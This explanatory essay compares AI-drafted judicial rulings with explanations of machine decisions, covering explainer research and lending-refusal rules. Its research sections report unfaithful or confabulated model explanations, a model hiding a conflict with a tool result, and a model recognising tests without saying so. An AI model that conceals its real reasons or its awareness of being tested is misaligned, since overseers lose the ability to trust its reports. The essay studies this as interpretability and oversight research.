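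The injunction gives better evidence of Wingate's thinking because by then he had heard live witnesses, and he wrote that he believed their testimony about the dangers of the law. One feared for her student group, and another thought schools might have to drop *Of Mice and Men*. But he had already blocked the law before hearing them, so their testimony may have confirmed a decision he had made for other reasons.

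### Why the appeals court chose a new judge

The Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no penalty on Wingate. Smith objected to both the fabrications and the legal analysis. He thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and treated the plaintiffs' fears about particular books and courses as proof of a constitutional violation, without analysing them independently.

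In deciding whether to reassign the case, the court considered whether Wingate would have trouble giving up views based on mistaken findings, how sending the case back to him would affect public respect for the courts, and how much work a new judge would have to repeat. National Law Review (2026) reproduces the passage. On the first point, Smith noted that Wingate had merely removed the false facts without saying why the order should survive. He also thought that an embarrassed judge would be tempted to show that his first view had been right.

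The Supreme Court had handled a similar temptation differently in *Chenery*, by returning the case to the same Commission, which reached the same result with a new explanation. Smith's solution protects better against reasons written to justify an old result after the fact, because the new judge has no earlier order to defend. It also takes more work, since the new judge has to learn the case from the beginning.

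Smith's opinion does not establish what drove Wingate's decision either. He accused Wingate of issuing orders "based on falsehoods and fabrications", but also of manipulating the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. If a policy agenda led Wingate to block the law, the fabrications probably did not. Smith suggested, as the charitable possibility, that an "AI agent" had mishandled the law. He could not tell from the text whether the judge, the clerk or Perplexity had produced the bad reasoning. Wingate had acknowledged AI use only in the July order.

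Only two judges endorsed these criticisms. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its last paragraph, which cancels the injunction and orders the reassignment, and wrote three sentences of her own. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a commentary hostile to Wingate, quotes those sentences and takes her silence about Smith's harsh language as a sign that she did not object to it. Her choice suggests more reserve than that, because she could have joined the whole opinion. She instead supported the outcome without adopting Smith's reasons, which is the honest alternative for a judge who likes a colleague's result better than his explanation.

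*Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 24 October 2026 the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask the appeals court for a rehearing. The blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused a rehearing.

### How many judges use AI to draft

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and a federal judge, made public in March. They emailed a random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 federal judges of four kinds, from bankruptcy judges to appeals judges, and 112 replied. About 38 percent of those who replied did not use AI in their work. Most of the rest used it only occasionally, and they preferred AI features in legal research services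 such as Westlaw to general tools such as ChatGPT.

Two of the 112 judges who answered (1.8 percent) reported using AI to draft documents for filing. Even if those 112 were typical, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 6.3 percent, or roughly 4 to 110 of the 1,738 judges. They may not have been typical, since 390 judges did not answer, and after the publicity about Neals and Wingate, a judge whose chambers drafted with AI had good reason to ignore the email.

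A judge may also not know whether his staff draft with AI. In June 2025, Neals could honestly have said that his chambers didn't use ChatGPT, because his intern had told nobody about using it. Clerks usually write the first drafts, so a survey about AI drafting needs to reach them and the interns, and preferably let them answer without their judge finding out.

The category "drafting" leaves out other ways AI can supply reasons. A clerk might ask a research tool for the strongest ground for affirming, read the cases it suggests and write every word of the opinion herself. The judge would correctly report that nobody had drafted with AI, although the ground came from the tool. Neals's intern was doing research, so even that case might not have counted as drafting.

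Outsiders can seldom tell from a published opinion whether AI helped draft it. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit reviewed a Texas election case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI for some aspects of a case about Texas election law. Judge Edith Jones wrote that it was uncertain whether he had meant this one (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). The three judges on the panel could not say whether AI had contributed to the ruling they were reviewing.

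Many of the judges in the survey welcomed AI's efficiency but worried about false citations and loss of skill. The worry about skill resembles Posner's argument that a judge who stops writing no longer learns from it. It also applies to clerks, many of whom take the job partly to learn how to reason through a case on paper.

### What the rules ask of judges

The federal courts' interim guidance on AI, which a task force prepared for judges and their staff, went out on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. According to the summary that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley, the guidance permits using and experimenting with AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. It recommends extreme caution with new legal questions and independent checks on everything AI produces, and it states that users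 are accountable for the result.

The summary does not say whether writing the reasons is a core judicial function. If the core function is only choosing who wins, a judge could comply with the guidance by voting to affirm, having AI supply the ground and the argument, and checking the citations. She would have delegated as much as the contract judge who tells her clerk only "affirm". If giving reasons is part of deciding, the warning covers her too. Courts have never settled this question for human clerks, and the task force may have wanted to avoid it.

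On disclosure, the guidance recommends only that users consider whether to reveal their use of AI, and to whom. It encourages individual courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The Administrative Office had described the guidance as temporary, but Grassley called for decisive and permanent rules in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. In October 2026, Robinson was still telling readers to watch whether courts would adopt more formal rules for chambers.

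The judiciary of England and Wales takes a similar approach in guidance it updated in 2025. The guidance allows judges to use generative AI as a secondary tool and holds them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It advises judges whose staff use AI to discuss that use with them. Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a losing party may never learn that AI was used to prepare it.

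Under both sets of guidance, a judge may take help from any source if she adopts the result, which means checking it and taking responsibility for it. That standard is sensible, but it assumes she knows how the draft was written. A judge reading a trusted clerk's draft may look mainly for weak arguments. If AI wrote parts of it, she also needs to check whether the witnesses exist. Telling the judge about AI use is therefore more urgent than telling the public. The intern in New Jersey told neither the judge nor the public.

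### If opinions become cheap

Before either of these incidents, the law professor Richard Re predicted in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that if AI lived up to optimistic forecasts, opinions would become easier to produce and therefore more common. This could help many losing parties, because AI could turn each of the one-sentence orders that busy appeals courts issue into a full explanation.

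The record so far gives Re's prediction little support. Two judges out of 112 is not widespread use. The first drafts in New Jersey and Mississippi may have taken little effort, but each led to a complaint from the lawyers, a replacement ruling and a senator's inquiry, and the Mississippi order also contributed to the loss of an injunction. Wingate's new procedure, with its second clerk and printed cases, adds work to every opinion. But the record is a poor test of the prediction, because Re was asking about AI that works well, and both chambers used mid-2025 tools and skipped the checks.

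Better tools would bring his prediction closer to coming true, but they would also remove the kind of evidence that exposed these two orders. An AI system that never invents a case would still lack the judge's reasons for her vote unless someone supplied them. Many of the added explanations would then be reasons found after the vote for a result the judges had reached on other grounds, or with little thought. A party who now gets only one sentence from the court at least knows that it has not explained its decision.

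Easily produced drafts could also improve a judge's decision if she asks for them before she votes. In the contract case, she could have AI draft one opinion on the meaning of "days", another on the procedural point and a third in favour of the wholesaler. She would see which arguments hold up, including her own, which the clerk's draft never tested. If she asks for the same drafts after voting and discards the one for the wholesaler, she is only choosing the most presentable reason for a decision she has already made.

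## Machine decisions explained by a separate system

A judge still decides the case, however much AI the judge's chambers use. When a lender's scoring model rejects a loan application, the model makes the decision, and a second program often produces the reasons. Like the wholesaler in the contract case, the applicant receives a statement of reasons but can't tell whether they led to the decision. However, researchers can run experiments on a lender's model that nobody could run on a judge.

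### What information the explainer gets

An explainer's chance of finding the operative reasons depends first on the information it has.

| What the explainer has | Machine example | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | A program that fills in the usual reasons for refusal | A clerk told "affirm" and given no file |
| The inputs and the outcome | A program that compares applicants' details with their scores | A clerk told "affirm" who also has the case file |
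| The decider's internal states | A program that turns the model's internal numbers into text | None |
| Everything the decider has | A model that explains its own answer | A judge who writes her own opinion |

The clerk in the contract case belongs in the second row because the trial transcript could not show which ground the judge had in mind. A program in the same position has an advantage over the clerk because it can compare thousands of decisions by the same model, and its operator can generate more at will.

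The last row may be overstated. A model that explains its own answer contains whatever produced that answer but may be unable to report it, just as a judge may be mistaken about why she voted as she did.

### Fitting a simple formula to a complicated model

Programs in the second row often rely on a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the decider's outputs. People can read the surrogate, so they use its reasons to explain the decider. The best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017.

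Suppose an applicant scored 585 and the lender requires 600. LIME creates a few thousand imaginary applicants by changing some of her details, such as her income and her debts. It runs the lender's model on each of them and records the scores. Then it looks for a simple formula that comes close to those scores, giving most weight to the imaginary applicants who resemble the real one. It chooses the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

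Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an imaginary applicant, f(z) is the lender's score for z, and g(z) is the formula's prediction. The weight w(z) is larger when z is more like the real applicant.

The formula might show that, for people like her, each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 3 points and each extra $1,000 of income raises it by 1. It predicts that she would have reached 600 with $5,000 less debt. The lender can check this by running its model again with the lower debt.

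SHAP instead divides the difference between her score and the average. Suppose applicants average 640, so she is 55 points below. The average prediction is 600 if the method holds only her debts fixed, 630 if it holds only her income fixed, and 585 if it holds both fixed. If SHAP counts debt first, debt accounts for 40 of the lost points and income for 15. If it counts income first, income accounts for 10 and debt for 45. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so it assigns 42.5 points to debt and 12.5 to income.

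*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as fitting a simple model to predict a complicated one's behaviour around a given input. Both also assume that effects are linear and additive, so they can miss a rule such as "debt matters only for people who rent". Either method is easy to use because it can be applied without knowing how the lender's model works inside, but even a good fit leaves much about those workings unknown.

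### Fifty mismatches in one district

A lender may want one simple rule that describes its model's decisions on all applicants. Suppose it tries the rule that the model refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. If the rule matches the model's decisions on 950 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 95 percent.

All 50 mismatches come from one district. The model refused all 60 applicants who live there, but the rule would have refused only 10, because the other 50 have modest debts. The rule's fidelity is therefore 100 percent outside the district and 17 percent inside it, a difference the overall figure doesn't show.

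The 10 matches inside the district are misleading too. These applicants have heavy debts, and the rule attributes their refusals to debt. But the model refuses people there whatever they owe, so paying off the debts would not have helped. These 10 cases count as successes in the fidelity score because the outputs agree.

The overall figure also includes many approved applicants, who don't need an explanation. Suppose the model refused 140 applicants outside the district because of their debt. That makes 200 refusals in all, and the rule gives the right reason for 140 of them, or 70 percent. Most of the 950 matches are approvals.

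The rule predicts approval for the 50 mismatched applicants, so it contains no reason for refusing them. Software that must always return a reason would still return one, perhaps the weakest item on the application.

### Two inputs that always move together

The lender could fix the rule by adding a clause that refuses everyone in the district, and the new rule would match all 1,000 decisions. But suppose that everyone in the district applied through the local branch, and nobody else used it. A clause that refuses everyone who used that branch would also match all 1,000 decisions. The first clause would mean that the applicant's address counted against her, and the second that she might have been approved if she had applied online.

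More records of the same kind would not settle this, so the lender has to run the model on two invented applicants with modest debts. One lives in the district but applied online, and the other lives elsewhere but applied at the branch.

| Whom the model refuses | In the district, applied online | Elsewhere, used the branch |
|---|---|---|
| District residents | Refused | Approved |
| Branch customers | Approved | Refused |
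| Anyone who is either | Refused | Refused |
| Only people who are both | Approved | Approved |

In the third row, the model is like a judge who had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Changing only a real applicant's address or only her branch makes no difference to the decision, so the lender has to change both at once to see an effect.

LIME varies an applicant's details separately, so it can create applicants with unusual combinations of details. A surrogate fitted only to real records has no such examples. Running the model on these extra applicants still shows only which inputs affect its decision, not what it uses them for. For example, the model might use the district as a sign of local house prices or of past defaults.

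Explanations in words have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses labels that researchers give to parts of a language model after looking at the inputs that activate each part most. A label can predict a part's activity well but describe only something that happens to accompany the real cause, so it may fail on new data.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

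Language models can explain their own decisions, or another model's, in ordinary sentences. If a model has special access to its own reasons, it should explain its decisions better than an outsider can.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", then ran it again without the hint to see whether its answer changed. They used the results to train a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict, for new questions, whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, to make the same predictions about Qwen.

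In a second test, the explainers had to predict how replacing some of Qwen's internal numbers with those it produced for a different sentence would affect its output. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was entirely correct.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
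| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, when the true share was about half. The copy outperformed Llama only after training.

The copy may also have had an easier way to predict the answers than examining its own reasoning. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, it could answer the question itself, and its answer would match Qwen's more often than Llama's would. The copy could then predict well because it decides the way Qwen does, without any insight into how Qwen decides.

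A third test supports the idea that similarity matters more than identity. The explainers described what individual parts of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and another model graded the descriptions out of 100. A trained copy of the model scored 76.2, but two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and a much larger Llama model scored 74.1 at best. Belinda Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their internal states were more like the target's. Training changed the copy while the original stayed fixed, so even the copy was not quite the decider and was closer to a clerk who thinks like the judge than to a judge who writes the opinion.

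People usually get explanations from models that have had no such training. Mayne and colleagues tested these for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in most pairs differed in no more than two details. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

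(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained useful information about how they decide.

To find out whether that information came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements were slightly less useful, lowering the score from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. They conclude that models have some access to themselves that outsiders lack.

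The replacement explanations kept between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had only the case and the answer, like a clerk who has the file and is told to affirm. Most of what made the self-explanations useful was therefore available without access to the decider. This may be because models from different companies learn from similar text and reason in similar ways.

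Some explanations made prediction worse. For the models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle cannot have been its whole reason. Across all the models, explanations removed only 6 percent of prediction errors on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 43 percent on diabetes cases.

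These tests used models as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar experiment that included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

An explanation can help a reader predict a system's decisions without accurately describing how the system made them. Mayne and colleagues took most of their cases from real records, in which some details rarely change separately. If the district and the branch nearly always go together, an explanation that names the wrong one will help the reader almost as much as one that names the right one.

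### Explainers that read internal states

A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. Some newer explainers take these numbers as input.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. They used about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came just before a given point in the text. They then tested these explainers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a word without stating it, the explainer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge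 that their explainers often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

An explainer may also be right without having learned anything from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier explainers on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better one was right 64 percent of the time on a Llama model, and the same model also scored 64 percent when given only the original text. On a second model, the text alone gave better results, 68 percent compared with 61 percent.

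They then taught a model invented facts about invented people. The explainers, which had not learned these facts, got none of them right from the model's activations. In the reverse experiment, only the explainer had learned the facts, so a faithful reading of the other model should have produced no right answers. Instead, the better explainer got between 12 and 45 percent right, depending on the type of fact. It was presenting its own knowledge as the other model's, as a clerk might present her own reasons as the judge's.

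Karvonen and colleagues later tried a version of this test on their own explainers. The explainers got about 14 percent right on open models, compared with about 5 percent without training, and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. So some information was coming from inside the models. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an explainer may still reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which makes good results hard to interpret.

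Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried a different kind of training that needs no known answers. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two copies of a model. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

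In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explainer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how parts of the model affect its output, supported this account. The explainer had found a consideration that influenced the model's answer but was missing from its response.

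The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude had a rhyme to complete, and the description of its internal state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and used the difference to adjust the model. Claude then ended the rhyme to match the edit about half the time. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction because it shows that the state affects what the model writes.

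Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. They apply this to another Anthropic finding, that Claude sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. But artificial wording and exam-style formatting vary in the same way, so the state might represent those instead of a belief about being tested, the same ambiguity as with the district and the branch.

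*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the general objection with an experiment on 40 conversations. A scoring program compared the true account of an internal state with false ones. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other states, but in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same state that contained one, two or four false claims. Guessing would have given 50 percent. Training that rewards reconstruction provides little incentive to remove a false detail that doesn't affect which state the description identifies.

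Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found a substantial rate of false claims about the input text, and this rate stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. An explainer can therefore improve by one measure while its individual statements become less reliable.

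Still, the descriptions can contain information missing from a model's answers to direct questions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify attributes of people who had written essays in English, such as their native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate with descriptions of its internal states than with the essay.

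Even an accurate description of this kind may not give a reason that affected the decision. A model can represent an applicant's district without using it to decide, just as a judge can know that the buyer in the contract case is nearly bankrupt without letting it affect her vote. To find out whether the model used the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the decision changes.

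People can also make explainers give misleading accounts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave explainers with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this text can affect the decision. It is the closest machine equivalent of a judge who works out her vote by writing the opinion.

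A model can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that an earlier team developed to detect this. Researchers can ask for an answer without the reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or the filler, it probably didn't depend on the written steps. If rewording changes the answer, the answer depended on something other than the meaning a reader would see.

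The tests show whether the model used the text to reach its answer, but text it didn't use can still be accurate. A judge may know how she will vote before she writes and still describe her reasons accurately. Likewise, a model that gives the same answer without writing anything might have done the same reasoning internally.

Other tests check whether the text omits something that influenced the answer. One early study added a suggested wrong answer to the question, or reordered the options, and found that this could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions on more ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different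 argument each time. They found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning depends on the task as well as the model. It is therefore risky to apply a result about hints in exam questions to loan decisions. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes a test that would work for both kinds of task. Researchers would change the factors presented as decisive in the written reasoning, then check whether the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies.

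### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Some products show users only a summary of this reasoning. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it said users would see a model-written summary instead of the original text. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the hidden text. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 in May 2025, it said it used a smaller model to condense long reasoning. It said only about 5 percent of the reasoning was long enough to need this.

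The program that writes the summary is like a clerk working from the judge's notes. It has a better source than a clerk who is told only to affirm, but omissions can happen at two stages. Suppose an applicant's district influences every decision, the model's reasoning mentions it in 60 percent of them, and the summariser keeps 90 percent of those mentions. Users would read about the district in only 54 percent of cases. When it is missing, they cannot tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out.

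The developer can check the second stage by comparing the summary with the hidden text. This does not test the first stage, because an accurate summary of unfaithful reasoning is still unfaithful to the decision. The second stage may matter too, since *Lie to Me* cites a finding that models' internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text they show to users. However, Mayne and colleagues reached the same general conclusion about usefulness whether they tested models' reasoning or the explanations meant for users.

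### Where the clerk comparison fails

A judge can send back a clerk's draft that doesn't reflect her reasons, and even a judge who signs without reading has had the chance to object. A loan model usually doesn't receive the explanation that a separate system gives for its decision.

The difference also affects the decision. If a clerk reports that an opinion "won't write", the judge may change her vote. But when a surrogate fails to fit the 50 refusals in one district, the refusals stand unless somebody has arranged for those cases to be reviewed when an explanation fails.

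A lender could ask the language model that made the decision whether the explanation is correct. The model's approval would be another output produced after the decision, so researchers would have to test it like any other self-explanation. The untrained Qwen model's poor predictions about itself are a reason not to trust such approval without testing it.

Anyone with access to a model can partly make up for this by running it again on altered inputs. A lender, for example, can change one applicant's district, keep everything else the same and get the model's new decision. Nobody can find out how the contract judge would have voted if the wholesaler's lawyer had never mentioned trade practice in his closing speech, because she cannot forget the speech and decide again. For the same reason, the Dutch experiment on assistants' memos had to give different versions to different judges and compare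 the groups.

This makes some questions about a model's operative reasons easier to answer than the same questions about a judge's, even if the model cannot usefully explain itself. It also means that people don't have to take an explainer's claims on trust. If the explainer attributes a decision to the applicant's debts, someone can lower the debt figure and see whether the decision changes.

Running a model again is less reliable when it gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above, answer each of their second cases many times. Its answers varied so much that even always predicting its most likely answer would have removed only 77.8 percent of the prediction errors. If an answer changes once after the input is changed, the difference might therefore be chance, so researchers need to run both versions repeatedly.

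The person running the test also needs the model that made the decision and the original data. If the lender has updated its model since it refused the loan, the test shows how a different model would have treated the applicant. An applicant has neither the model nor the data, so she depends on the lender to run the test and report the result.

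## Machine decisions explained by the deployer's staff

When a lender uses a model to reject an application, the applicant usually gets a letter from the lender's staff. The sender may know less about the decision than a law clerk whose judge said only "affirm", because the clerk has at least read the case, while the sender may have only a code on a screen.

### From the model to the letter

An outside vendor often builds the lender's scoring model. The vendor's analysts know which facts the model uses and how well it predicted past defaults, but they know nothing about this applicant. They may also know little about the lender's customers. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, notes in its guidance that vendors develop generic scorecards on a population that includes people outside a bank's normal customer base.

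The model then scores the application, and the lender refuses it if the score is too low. Software picks the factors that lowered the score most and assigns each a reason code, a number that stands for a short phrase. Whoever wrote the list of codes knew which factors could lower an applicant's score, but not which ones would lower hers.

A template turns the codes into a letter. Regulation B, the federal rule on credit refusals, comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons, such as "length of employment". The Federal Reserve Board (2011) revised these forms to also disclose the credit score a lender had used, as Congress now required. Many lenders' codes will not fit the checklist exactly. Suppose a model counts how often people have moved in the past five years, and the nearest phrase is "length of residence". An applicant who moved three times in the first year and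 then stayed at one address for four would think from the letter that four years was too short.

An employee may check the letter or answer the applicant's phone call. She knows the lender's policies and can see the codes, but unless she reviewed the application herself, she, like the applicant, got the reasons from the software. Signing the letter in her name or the lender's commits the lender to those reasons but doesn't show that anyone compared them with the model's decision.

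### What Regulation B asks for

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. It requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so in the letter rather than substitute a more plausible reason, even if she cannot see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

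Courts rarely hold judges to a rule as demanding as Regulation B. Such a rule would have required the judge in the contract case to mention the contract's wording, because that was why she voted to affirm.

The commentary also covers decisions that people make, alone or with a model. If an employee decides alone, the reasons must come from what that employee actually reviewed. If an application passes the model and an employee then refuses it, the letter must give the employee's reasons, even if the model considered the same facts. If the score is inconclusive and an employee makes the final decision, the letter must give reasons from both the model and the employee's review.

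The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The same letter may contain a second list of reasons. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, another federal law requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the lender's refusal, and under the commentary they cannot replace the lender's own reasons. An applicant could easily confuse the two lists.

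### How two permitted methods name different reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To choose the reasons for a refusal, the lender can look for the factors on which she scored furthest below a comparison group. The CFPB accepts either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark as that group. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

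The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose factor A is debt and factor B is length of employment, and higher points are better on both.

| | A: debt | B: length of employment |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 40 | 55 |
| Average of barely accepted applicants | 60 | 70 |
| Her shortfall against them | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 48 | 72 |
| Her shortfall against them | 8 | 17 |

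A lender would name debt as the main reason for refusing her if it compared her with barely accepted applicants, and length of employment if it compared her with all applicants. The model, her application and the refusal are the same in both cases, but she might respond to the first letter by paying off a loan and to the second by staying in her job.

Either change alone might not be enough. Suppose these are the only two factors, the pass mark is 128, and she has 95 points. Raising her debt score to the average for barely accepted applicants would bring her total to 115, and doing the same for employment instead would bring it to 110, so the lender would still refuse her.

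A letter that named both factors would avoid this problem. It would also be safer legally, because the commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. But if a scorecard has 15 factors and the lender lists four, the choice of comparison can still determine which factor takes the fourth spot. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

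The vendor can also affect which factors the letter lists. The commentary allows lenders to compare applicants with averages calculated while the scorecard was being developed. If the vendor calculated those averages from many lenders' customers, the letter may list a factor because the applicant compares badly on it with people who never applied to this lender.

Many newer models do not add up separate points for each factor, so the lender cannot make either comparison directly. It needs explanation software to estimate how much each factor mattered, and its letter can be no more accurate than that estimate.

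### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on AI

The CFPB used to offer published answers to some of these problems. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It warned in a footnote that lenders who explain a model with an approximation must be able to check its accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused someone. "Length of residence" would probably fail that test for the applicant who had moved three times.

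Neither circular is in force. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that nobody should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

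The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the commentary, so a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule. But lenders no longer have the agency's explicit warning about AI and the checklist. A lender that picks the closest reason on the checklist could now argue more easily that it has done enough, though it would still have to explain how that reason accurately describes a factor its model scored.

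### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask for more than the name of a factor. They have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that phrase means, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

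An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes her attempts to find out why. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose anything more, and lost in 2019. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it thought the firm had told her enough, although the firm had disclosed nothing more since losing.

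CK sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that what the firm had told her seemed inconsistent with the refusal. The firm had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not resolve the discrepancy, but it considered the possibility that the firm had made a separate profile for the operator and never sent it to her. In that case, the firm may have accurately described one calculation while the operator acted on another.

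The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. If the two results differed, the firm had to explain the difference. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. But the firm still had to explain the model, however complex it was. A court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

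In the scorecard example, the applicant could learn from such a statement that lower debt and a longer time in her job would have been enough together, but neither would have been alone. That is much more useful than being given only "debt" or "length of employment" as the reason.

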